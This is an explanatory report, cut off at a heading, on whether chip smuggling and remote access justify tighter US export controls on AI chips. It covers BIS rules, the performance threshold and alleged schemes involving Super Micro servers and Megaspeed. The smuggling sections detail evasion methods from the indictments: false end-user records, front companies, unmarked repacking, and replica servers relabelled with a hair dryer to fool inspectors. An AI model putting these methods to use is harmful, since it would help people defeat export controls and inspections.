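# Do chip smuggling and model distillation justify tighter export controls on AI chips?

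## What the export controls cover and what they are for

Export controls on AI chips are United States rules that bar companies from sending the most powerful of these chips to China and certain other countries without a government license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. It issued the first in October 2022 and has revised them repeatedly since. They affect Nvidia most, the California company that designs the best-known AI chips, including the H100, the H200 and the newer Blackwell series.

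Chinese companies have kept using American technology despite the export controls. Smugglers have brought chips into China. Chinese developers also rent chips in data centers abroad (remote access), and some have trained models on the outputs of American models (distillation). Supporters of the controls cite these practices as reasons to tighten them, while critics worry about how tighter rules would affect American sales and alliances. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced questions about smuggling at a Senate hearing, as ABC News reported in *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

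### What AI chips do, and why governments can control them

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and both making and using the model consist of arithmetic on them. The basic step is a multiplication followed by an addition. AI chips carry out huge numbers of these steps at the same time, which ordinary processors cannot do. In training, a developer repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters, using thousands of chips together for weeks or months. In inference, the finished model answers requests. The computing power used for either is called compute.

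*China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, names two properties that make a chip useful for this work: how many calculations it completes per second and how fast it moves data in and out (its memory bandwidth). Training needs plenty of both. Inference often depends more on memory bandwidth, because the chip spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory.

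The total number of chips matters as well as the quality of each one. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a study from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, lists what a country gains from more compute. The country can support more AI companies, and each can train bigger models, run more experiments, and serve more users or let a model work longer on a single answer.

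Chips suit export control better than the other ingredients of AI because they are physical objects that only a handful of companies can make well. Anyone with an internet connection can copy an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters its developer has published), and researchers can take their ideas abroad with them. Nvidia relies on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make its chips. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, cannot buy the best production machines because the United States and its allies restrict those too, and McGuire judges that this has held it to a manufacturing process that Nvidia last used for a chip released in 2020. A Chinese firm that cannot buy from Nvidia therefore has no equal supplier at home. McGuire, who supports the controls, also calls hardware the only part of AI in which the United States is ahead, with China level or better in data, talent, algorithms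 and electricity. That is a strong claim, and the case for controlling chips requires only that they be scarce and hard to replace.

The scale of large AI data centers also helps enforcers, because a few suitcases of smuggled chips aren't enough to build one. In June 2025, the Colossus data center of Elon Musk's xAI held 200,000 H100 and H200 chips by IFP's count, and a server with just eight H200s draws up to 10 kilowatts. Smuggling a few suitcases of chips can still be profitable, though, because each chip is small and sells for a high price.

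### How a control works

An exporter has to ask what the product is, where it is going, who will get it and what they will do with it. Any one of the answers can mean that the exporter needs a license.

The first test is whether the item is on the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalog of controlled goods, where AI chips fall mainly under entry 3A090. The second is the destination. China belongs to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, and BIS treats Macau the same way. The third is the customer. The license requirement covers any firm whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the firm operates, so a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. BIS reminded exporters of this in guidance issued in May (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The fourth is end use, which can depend on what the seller knows. The control on data centers that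 BIS added in November 2026 applies when the exporter has "knowledge" that the chips will supply large amounts of compute to Chinese firms, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The Entity List names foreign organizations that may not receive controlled goods without a license. In October 2023, BIS added two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. Foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, then needed a license to supply them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The requirement also applied to foundries outside the United States, because BIS claims authority over foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. Without that claim, the controls would have little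 force, because Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan.

A license requirement allows sales that BIS approves. BIS reviews each application under a stated policy, which often decides the outcome. Applicants should expect a refusal under a "presumption of denial", while under case-by-case review the agency weighs the particular sale. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of the H200 and similar chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions. Sellers still needed a license but now had a realistic chance of getting one.

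These controls apply only when there is an export, and for years BIS did not treat renting out a computer as one. The agency took this position on cloud computing in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore lawfully use over the internet a chip that it could not lawfully buy.

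### The performance threshold

To decide which chips are powerful enough to control, BIS uses a measure that it calls total processing performance, or TPP. The definition appears in the text of entry 3A090 that the agency printed in February 2025, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

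MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. The 2 is there because the industry usually counts each multiply-and-add as two operations. A manufacturer's datasheet figure already includes this doubling, so it only has to be multiplied by the bit length. Chips perform more operations per second on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length offsets this. If different bit lengths give different results, the highest result is used.

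The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800. In BIS's example, a chip reaches it with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers (600 × 8) or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers (300 × 16).

Nvidia lists 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits for the faster version of the H100, but that figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. BIS counts only dense calculations, which don't skip zeros, so the correct figure is half as large, 1,979 trillion, and the TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The 16-bit figure gives the same TPP, since Nvidia lists 1,979 trillion operations per second with sparsity, and half of that times 16 is also 15,832. The H100's TPP is therefore 3.3 times the threshold, as is that of the H200, which has the same processing power and better memory.

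Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the limits. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores* lists its speeds as 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 148 trillion at 16 bits. Both speeds give a TPP of 2,368, a little less than half the main threshold.

| Chip | Trillion dense operations per second | TPP | Multiple of the 4,800 threshold | H100-equivalents by TPP |
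|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 (8-bit) | 2,368 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| H100, H200 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 15,832 | 3.3 | 1 |
| GB300 (Blackwell) | 15,000 (4-bit) | 60,000 | 12.5 | 3.8 |

BIS also controls weaker chips if they pack their performance into a small area, so that a designer cannot avoid the controls by splitting a powerful chip into pieces. It measures this by performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimeters. A data-center chip is controlled at a density of 1.6 if its TPP is between 2,400 and 4,800, and at 3.2 if its TPP is between 1,600 and 2,400. The H20's TPP of 2,368 puts it just inside the lower band, where it needs an area above 740 square millimeters to avoid control. It uses the H100's large piece of silicon with the performance reduced, as Tom's Hardware describes, and BIS counts the whole area of that silicon even if some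 of its circuits don't work. IFP puts the H100 at almost ten times the threshold, which is correct for the 1,600 threshold but not for the 4,800 one.

The last column of the table uses H100-equivalents, the common unit for adding up different chips. A chip's H100-equivalent is the number of H100s with the same computing power, so 100,000 H20s equal about 15,000 H100-equivalents. The conversion depends on the number format. At 8 bits, the format that IFP found more common in training at the end of 2025, a GB300 does 5,000 trillion operations per second and equals 2.5 H100s. By TPP, which uses the 4-bit figure, it equals 3.8. The choice of format alone can make estimates of national totals differ by half.

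A larger gap in TPP is that it does not measure memory bandwidth. *The H20 Problem*, from the think tank IFP, reported that the H20 was 20% faster than the H100 at inference, although it has 15% of the H100's TPP. The H20's memory bandwidth is also about 20% higher, at 4 terabytes per second against the H100's 3.35. The February 2025 text of the controls sets no memory bandwidth limit for processors and covers only high-bandwidth memory sold by itself, although McGuire describes bandwidth as a second limit in the controls. BIS has since moved toward such a limit. By late 2025 the H20 needed a license for China despite its low TPP, and the January 2026 policy for the H200 caps both memory bandwidth and TPP.

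### The rules since October 2022

The first controls, in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), stopped sales to China of chips at or above the level of Nvidia's A100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links to other chips. A year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS rewrote entry 3A090 so that the speed of those links no longer mattered. The new rule covered both models, as Tom's Hardware explained in *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market*, and Nvidia followed with the H20. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the controls and claimed jurisdiction over more foreign-made goods. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up a worldwide licensing system, but BIS never enforced it. Policy loosened in January 2026 with an opening for the H200, then tightened that November with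 new limits on remote access and on exports to five more countries.

### The official aims

BIS states the military aim most fully in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule. (By executive order, the rule uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence".) The agency wants to keep Chinese companies from training and running advanced models that could support military and intelligence work. Its examples are more effective weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick products or videos for users, because BIS says they do not pose the same threat.

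A second aim is to keep the United States ahead in AI. In its January 2026 policy, BIS cited the need to maintain American "technological superiority" and the security benefits of leading in AI. McGuire similarly describes the controls' purpose since 2022 as gaining the largest possible American advantage by making it hard for China to develop or run models at scale.

These aims need different measures of success. A weapons laboratory that wants to run an existing model may need only a few dozen chips, and no border regime will reliably keep that many out of a country of China's size. A lead in AI depends on total computing power, so a leak of a few dozen chips makes little difference. The November rule fits the second aim better, whatever its preamble says, because its control on data centers starts at an aggregate TPP of 12 million, or about 758 H100s.

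BIS also has a commercial goal. Its press release for the same rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the agency is committed to the worldwide adoption of American technology for legitimate business. Every license that slows a sale to Malaysia or Brazil works against that goal. According to the law firm Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026), the government used export controls more as a tool of foreign policy in 2025 and early 2026 than it had before, which makes it harder to say what a given rule is meant to achieve.

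### Evasion, effect and cost

Arguments for tighter controls often combine three separate questions. One is the factual question of whether Chinese buyers evade the controls. They do, though how many chips get through is disputed. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the research group C4ADS, Mishel Kondi (2026) used Chinese procurement records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace likely routes by which restricted Nvidia chips reach China.

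Judging whether the controls work despite evasion requires comparing what Chinese firms have with what they would have if they could buy freely. Smuggling can occur on too small a scale to change the balance. McGuire cites Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, as evidence that the controls work. Even on generous assumptions, the chips Huawei produced in 2025 had about 5% of the computing power of those Nvidia produced. But that figure mostly reflects the separate restrictions on chipmaking machines. It explains why Chinese firms want Nvidia's chips so badly, but doesn't measure how many they get.

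Supporters of a new export control need to show what it would stop that existing law does not, and how much it would harm American companies and the countries that buy from them. Proof of smuggling is not enough, because smuggling is already illegal and the remedy may be more inspectors. Much remote access to chips, however, was lawful, so only a new rule could restrict it. Distillation, in which a firm trains a model on another model's answers, doesn't break any chip rule. It requires access to those answers, and it matters to chip policy only if having fewer chips would make the firm less able to use them.

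## How restricted chips are smuggled into China

In the largest smuggling cases publicly known so far, the chips reached China inside servers, the computers used in data centers. Nvidia supplies chips to server makers, which often put eight in one machine and sell the machines to cloud companies and other large users. Smugglers can therefore start with an ordinary purchase. They need a company outside China that will order servers in its own name, and a way to move the servers to China after delivery.

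Much of the public evidence on how restricted chips are smuggled into China comes from one prosecution over servers made by Super Micro Computer, a company in San Jose, California. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged two of its managers and a broker with conspiring to send its servers to China, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. On December 8, 2026, prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaced the first set of charges with a wider one. They added a Chinese businessman as a defendant and tied the scheme to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, according to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026).

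An indictment is only an accusation. The evidence on smuggling ranges from guilty pleas to press reports based on unnamed sources. The table shows the legal status of the main people and companies as of December 8, 2026.

| Person or company | Role | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun | Broker in the Super Micro case | Pleaded guilty in October 2026 |
| Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw | Co-founder of Super Micro | Pleaded not guilty, awaiting trial |
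| Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang | General manager in Super Micro's Taiwan office | Charged, fugitive |
| Shuwei "Sam" Shao | Owner of a Chinese electronics company | Charged, fugitive |
| Super Micro | Server maker | Not charged |
| Megaspeed | Cloud company in Singapore | Not charged; on the Entity List since November 2026 |
| Hao Global | Company in Texas | Pleaded guilty |
| Chief executive of Aperia | Head of an Nvidia cloud partner | Accused in Singapore, pleaded not guilty |

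### From the order to the Chinese user

Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. The two managers allegedly directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers from Super Micro as if for its own use. The servers contained H100s, H200s and B200s (a Blackwell chip), according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the March indictment.

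Super Micro should have caught the problem by checking the customer and the end use. The size of the orders was a warning. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, cites a Bloomberg report that a Bangkok firm called OBON received the servers, worth about $2.5 billion. He notes that they would have needed over 100 megawatts of data center capacity, while Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total.

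A rough calculation supports him. Megaspeed's known imports averaged about $34,000 per chip. At that price, $2.5 billion buys about 74,000 chips, enough for about 9,200 servers with eight chips each. If each server draws 10 kilowatts, together they need 92 megawatts, not counting cooling. A little-known company that needs that much power in Thailand should be able to identify the building where the servers will run.

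As Company-1's purchases grew, Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang tried to get the holds lifted, that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and that he helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data center space. Liaw also pressed compliance staff who had raised concerns to finish their reviews faster, according to the Associated Press account in Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026). If the allegations are true, the check failed because the people under suspicion had more power in the company than the compliance staff. Liaw was a senior vice president and sat on the board.

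The sale also required paperwork showing who would use the servers. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly prepared false records that named Company-1 as the end user. Such records protect against diversion only if the seller checks them, and two of the seller's managers allegedly knew these were false.

Workers often assembled the servers in the United States. Super Micro then shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. False records showed the servers staying with Company-1, which made it look as if no license to export them to China was needed. Neither the defendants nor Super Micro ever had one, so BIS had no application to review. A license requirement for sales to Southeast Asia would let the agency question such an order before the servers leave. But its reviewers would see the same false leases, so the benefit would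 depend on whether they looked beyond the documents.

For the last leg, Company-1 allegedly used a shipping and logistics firm to repack the servers in unmarked boxes and send them to China. Customs officers along the way might have opened the boxes, but BIS doesn't run Southeast Asian ports, where officers enforce their own countries' laws. The United States claims authority over re-exports, which lets prosecutors bring a case afterward but doesn't provide inspectors at those ports.

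### The dummy servers

Inspectors can also visit a buyer after delivery to see whether the goods are where they should be. Super Micro audited Company-1 in August 2025, and the Commerce Department prepared its own check, a post-shipment verification, for December 2025. According to prosecutors, the defendants prepared for such visits by placing thousands of non-working replicas of Super Micro's servers where Company-1 claimed to be storing its purchases, because the real servers had already gone to China.

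Prosecutors say some of the replicas from the August audit were reused for the Commerce Department's inspection. Before officials arrived, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked the replicas and used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes. They then packed the replicas into Super Micro's boxes. Warehouse surveillance cameras recorded the work, and prosecutors published images from the footage.

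A replica with the right sticker can fool an inspector who only counts boxes and reads serial numbers, but not one who switches on a few machines picked at random. The August audit took place about three months after the largest shipments that prosecutors describe, so even a perfect inspection would have found the loss too late to recover the servers. Tracking software on the chips might shorten that delay.

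### How much the Super Micro case involves

In the March charges, the case's best-known figure, $2.5 billion, was the value of the servers that Company-1 bought in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors said that the scheme sent at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers to China between late April and mid-May 2025, about a fifth of that total. News reports on the December indictment describe a scheme to divert the full $2.5 billion, which would mean that Company-1 passed on almost all the servers it bought.

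Even the smaller figure, $510 million, would buy about 15,000 chips at Megaspeed's average price. Even if every chip was an H100, that is about 20 times the threshold for the November 2026 rule's control on data centers. Smuggling on this scale could affect a country's lead in AI.

Super Micro presents itself as a victim. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote in March that the accused had deceived the company, and its independent directors opened an investigation that also covers its trade compliance program. The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) reports that the company blamed "three rogue individuals" in December. The charges partly support this account, since prosecutors say the defendants set out to fool the compliance team. But one of the three was a co-founder who was still on the board when prosecutors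 charged him, and another was a manager in the Taiwan office that the servers passed through.

Each defendant faces three charges, for conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods out of the United States and to defraud the government. The combined maximum is 30 years in prison, according to Scribner (2026), in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*. Liaw pleaded not guilty on April 1, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Only Sun has admitted guilt, by pleading guilty to conspiring to violate the export controls. That plea makes it hard to dispute that a conspiracy existed, but it doesn't show what Liaw knew or how many servers reached China.

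### The charges that involve Megaspeed

In the December indictment, prosecutors describe another alleged route besides Company-1. They say Shao financed the purchase of Super Micro servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated the servers' shipment to China. He allegedly used his own companies as a front to hide from Super Micro who the orders were for. Prosecutors write that Megaspeed "purports to provide legitimate cloud computing services" but also helps divert Nvidia technology to China. The Associated Press called this the Trump administration's most definitive allegation yet against Megaspeed.

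Super Micro had blocked Megaspeed as a customer in February 2025. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) gives the most detail on what allegedly happened next, but the site produces its stories with AI tools, so its account deserves some caution. According to its summary of the indictment, Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass Super Micro's compliance process. Liaw then asked Sun to use a Japanese company to order more than 1,000 servers on Shao's behalf, and wrote that Megaspeed was the real buyer. In July 2025, Liaw texted Shao to suggest a quick order of 256 more, a message that the Associated Press also reports.

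These allegations illustrate the limits of blocking customers by name. Super Micro had identified a suspicious buyer and stopped selling to it, as the rules require. The buyer allegedly returned within months through another company, with inside help. The Entity List has the same weakness, since new or unknown companies are not on it.

The new charges are also relevant to the military aim of the controls. One of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to the Justice Department statement reported in The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Prosecutors say the customers included a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military. This is unusually direct evidence that buyers with military ties acquire smuggled chips. However, those ties do not show what a customer did with the chips, since a conglomerate may also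 have ordinary commercial uses for them.

### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer long before the indictment. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures that Grunewald collects. It installed servers in Southeast Asian data centers and rented them out, including to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. This was generally legal, so a large volume of imports is not by itself evidence of smuggling. Investigators wanted to know whether the chips were still in Southeast Asia.

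In late 2025, at the US government's request, Nvidia audited Megaspeed. It found about 86,000 of the chips and could not find the other 50,000, or 37% of the total. Bloomberg also reported that Nvidia had told US officials about visiting eight data center operators, and that two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more Megaspeed warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips. Jensen Huang went further and said Nvidia had "counted every one". The company has not said how many chips it found on the later visits.

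The Super Micro case makes those later visits weaker evidence. If smugglers can fill a warehouse with labeled replicas, counting the servers there proves little unless someone also turned them on. The location is also odd, because 50,000 chips cost about $1.7 billion at Megaspeed's average price, and a rental company earns nothing from servers in storage. There could be an innocent explanation, such as a shortage of finished data center space. Nvidia could settle much of the doubt by publishing how many chips it found, where they were and whether they worked.

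Other press reports suggest smuggling, but their evidence is weaker. The Information, citing people familiar with a related Chinese company, reported that Megaspeed either rented its chips to Chinese customers from Southeast Asia or physically shipped them to China. It is unclear how many went each way. Citing two people who know former Megaspeed executive Alice Huang, the same outlet reported that she helped arrange at least $7.5 billion in shipments through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. It is not known how many of these chips are also counted in Megaspeed's own imports, so adding the two totals could count the same chips twice.

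US officials have accused Alice Huang of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Prosecutors did not name her in the December indictment or accuse her of wrongdoing, but they refer to an "Owner-1" of Megaspeed. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Owner-1 is Huang. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling and says its business is lawful. It has also said it is conducting an internal investigation.

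Megaspeed's ownership may matter as much as the missing chips. Kondi found a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. If Megaspeed had a Chinese parent, its purchases would have required a license even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. The legal problem would then cover all the restricted chips it bought, not only those Nvidia could not find. When New York Times reporters visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees and heard that most of the directors were based in China. This suggests a Chinese connection, but having directors in China does not make a company Chinese under the rule.

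The authorities acted slowly. The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia put the company on its no-sale list in June 2025, but BIS did not add it to the Entity List until November 2026, about 17 months later. BIS can list a company without a criminal conviction, so the listing does not prove the smuggling allegation. Unlike Nvidia's decision, however, the listing binds every other supplier.

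### Smaller cases and the trail in public records

Guilty pleas are firmer evidence than the Megaspeed reports, though on a smaller scale. Hao Global, a Texas company, pleaded guilty in a case over at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips that it exported or tried to export. In Singapore, the chief executive of Aperia is accused of running a smuggling operation and has pleaded not guilty. Aperia was one of the first companies in Southeast Asia that Nvidia named as an official cloud partner, a status Megaspeed also held. That status is supposed to assure other suppliers that a company is sound, so it is a poor sign that two partners have come under suspicion.

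There is less evidence about who uses the chips once they are in China. One possible case involves Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. According to Chinese financing documents reported by Bloomberg, an online liquor seller's subsidiary sold banned Nvidia servers to a company that distributes drones, and Moonshot rents them from that company inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are accurate, a leading AI developer can get access to smuggled chips through several Chinese companies with no background in computing, without dealing with a smuggler itself.

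Kondi's C4ADS study of Chinese and Southeast Asian records describes three ways restricted chips reach China, including opaque ownership like Megaspeed's and direct purchases by universities and research institutes. Between July 2025 and January 2026, these institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. They bought the chips through companies without credentials, as part of larger contracts worth millions of dollars. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defense industry.

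Fifty-six chips would fill only seven servers, though that is enough to run a model. These institutions paid about $30,000 a chip, no more than Megaspeed paid for chips bought through legal channels, although Megaspeed's price probably includes more of the server. If smuggled chips were extremely scarce in China, buyers there would presumably have to pay far more. But the sample is too small, and the mix of chips too uncertain, for this to be strong evidence.

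The remaining route is through Southeast Asian trade networks. Kondi identified 50 shipments of restricted chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. The average shipment was worth about $268,000, roughly the price of one eight-chip server, so these networks seem to trade in single machines, unlike the bulk orders in the Super Micro case.

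Kondi counted only chips that the records mention explicitly, so some exporters declared restricted chips more or less openly, without using dummy servers or unmarked boxes, and still got them through. Better cooperation between BIS and customs services in the region could address this without new restrictions on sales. Kondi recommends it, along with real checks on users after a sale.

She writes that her findings almost certainly understate the true volume, and the criminal cases support this. The servers that prosecutors say went to China in about three weeks of 2025 were worth 38 times as much as all 50 shipments. Smugglers who repack their goods and falsify the documents will not appear in a search of trade records. Her figures show that several routes exist, but they are a poor basis for estimating how much passes through them.

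### Nvidia's change of position

Nvidia long played down chip smuggling. In May 2025, Jensen Huang said that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He said that one of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tonnes, too heavy to carry in a backpack, and that buyers monitor themselves carefully. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) compares these remarks with Huang's testimony to a Senate committee on December 3, 2026, when he said he regretfully believed that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" and described the supply chain as vast, with leaks along the way.

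The servers' weight is a poor reason to doubt that they are smuggled, because freight companies move two-tonne loads every day and the alleged Super Micro scheme used ordinary shipping throughout. A server that size is hard to hide from someone looking for it, but the alleged smugglers avoided giving anyone a reason to look. The timing of Huang's denial is also awkward for Nvidia. He spoke in mid-May 2025, at the end of the weeks in which prosecutors say half a billion dollars' worth of servers went to China, and a month later Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sale list. Neither fact shows that Huang knew of any smuggling when he denied it, and the Justice Department has said that it has no evidence he broke the law.

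His admission was general. He also told lawmakers that week that Nvidia had not found evidence of diversion by Megaspeed, though he promised to "get to the bottom" of it. Prosecutors unsealed the new indictment five days after the hearing. By then Nvidia had told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that its next quarterly report would be late because the company was examining possible export control violations and reviewing its disclosures.

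Nvidia's sales records could not have shown where the chips were. In its 2025 fiscal year, the company billed customers in Singapore for $23.7 billion, 18% of its revenue, but shipments to Singapore accounted for less than 2%. Nvidia said that customers used Singapore to centralize their invoices and that the products almost always went elsewhere. This practice is lawful and the gap does not measure smuggling, but it does mean that a chip's billing address is a poor guide to its location. In the Super Micro case, the chips also passed from Nvidia to a server maker and then to an intermediary before anyone allegedly broke the law, so requiring Nvidia to vet its direct customers would not have covered Company-1.

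## How Chinese firms use restricted chips without importing them

A Chinese company can get remote access to restricted chips by renting them in a data center abroad. This requires only a contract and a good internet connection, whereas smugglers have to get heavy machines past customs.

### How a rental works

INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health care, is a typical customer. Nvidia sold chips to Aivres, a server maker in California, and the servers went to an operator in Jakarta that rents computing power to INF Tech, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarized by Tom's Hardware. The arrangement gave INF Tech access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in 32 racks, equivalent to about 5,800 H100s. That is nearly eight times the threshold for data centers in the November 2026 rule. Lawyers called the arrangement completely legal.

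The chips stay in Indonesia, and only data crosses the Chinese border. The customer uploads its programs and training data, the chips do the calculations, and the customer downloads the result. After a training run, that result is the finished model, which is easy to move. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive or can be sent over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes.

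The operator normally owns the chips, pays for the building and electricity, and takes the loss if customers leave. Small customers pay by the hour. A company that trains large models needs thousands of chips in one place at the same time, so it usually reserves them for months or years, which for the company is close to owning them.

### Why renting was generally legal

Before November 2026, whether chips needed a license depended mainly on where they were going and where the company receiving them was headquartered. The table shows how BIS's rules applied to four arrangements.

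| Owner of the chips | Location of the chips | User | License needed to supply the chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese company | China | The owner | Yes |
| Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company | Malaysia | The Chinese parent | Yes |
| Singaporean company | Malaysia | Chinese company, over the internet | Generally no |
| Californian subsidiary of a Chinese company | California | Any company | Generally no |

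Whether a license was required to serve a Chinese user from chips in Malaysia could depend on who owned the chips. BIS controlled exports of goods, software and technology, but it regarded computing power as a service. Someone who rents a chip never receives it. BIS had long reasoned in a similar way about software. A foreign customer could use a program on an American server without this counting as an export, as long as the customer couldn't download the program or receive its code or a license key, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

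BIS introduced the headquarters test in November 2023, and the AI Diffusion Rule later moved it to a different part of the regulations. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, exporters didn't know whether the test still applied. BIS confirmed a year later, on May 31, 2026, that it did, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains on its blog CM Trade Law (2026). The agency added that legitimate data center operators did not have to stop using the chips they already had.

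Some rentals may still have broken the law. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) describes overseas data centers for Chinese customers as a legal gray area, because serving those customers can be unlawful if the operator is acting on behalf of a Chinese company. In the November 2026 rule, BIS also made claims about the legal status of earlier deployments, but Morrison Foerster calls those claims "contestable". An operator that relied on the agency's old opinions has a reasonable defense, though a weaker one if it was only nominally independent.

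### Who controlled Megaspeed's chips

Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose missing chips Nvidia tried to find, is the best test of that distinction. It began in 2023, when a Chinese gaming and cloud company called 7Road split off its overseas business. 7Road's owners include the Chinese central government and several local governments.

The New York Times found that after the split, Megaspeed's owner on paper was a shell company belonging to a Singaporean based in Shanghai. The shell company used the address of an accounting firm, where employees said they didn't know how to reach him. Nvidia's compliance team nevertheless concluded that Megaspeed had "no China shareholders" and belonged to a company headquartered outside China. That conclusion addressed the test in the rules but didn't establish who had paid for the chips or who decided how to use them.

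Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, appears to have had a large part in both. *MegaSpeed*, a review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel for the research firm SemiAnalysis, names Alibaba as Megaspeed's primary customer. Alibaba also lent the company money and took Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral, according to a Financial Times report that Grunewald cites. He writes that it looks almost as if Alibaba owned the chips.

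Alibaba was both Megaspeed's lender and its main customer, and it could not legally have bought the chips itself without a license. Data center companies often borrow against their equipment, customers sometimes finance their suppliers, and a loan does not make the lender an owner. But if Megaspeed failed to repay, Alibaba would have a claim on the business that held the chips. Taking over that business would raise the licensing question that the rental avoided, because the chips would then belong to a company with a Chinese parent.

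A contract can separate the powers that usually come with ownership. Megaspeed could hold legal title to the chips while Alibaba used them, lent some of the money and had a claim on the business if Megaspeed defaulted. To judge whether Alibaba controlled the chips, investigators would need to know whether it chose the hardware, whether it had to pay for idle machines, and whether Megaspeed could rent the machines to anyone else. The loan is a good reason to ask for the contracts, but it doesn't prove control by itself.

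There are signs that Megaspeed wasn't an ordinary cloud company. Nanos and colleagues could not get access to any of its services for testing, although a company that had sold all its capacity might also turn new customers away. A human resources manager told the Times that most clients were Chinese. Nvidia called Megaspeed "a small commercial cloud" in October 2025, but Megaspeed's known chip imports through that November equaled about two-thirds of the number in xAI's Colossus that June. More than half of the imported chips were Blackwells, according to customs records reported by Crypto News Navigator.

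In an October 2025 letter to the Commerce Secretary, Senator Tom Cotton called the Megaspeed case "diversion" (Office of Senator Cotton, 2025). That word fits the allegation that the company sent chips to China, but not the rentals to Alibaba if the chips stayed in Malaysia and the company's owner really was Singaporean.

### Chinese-owned buyers in California

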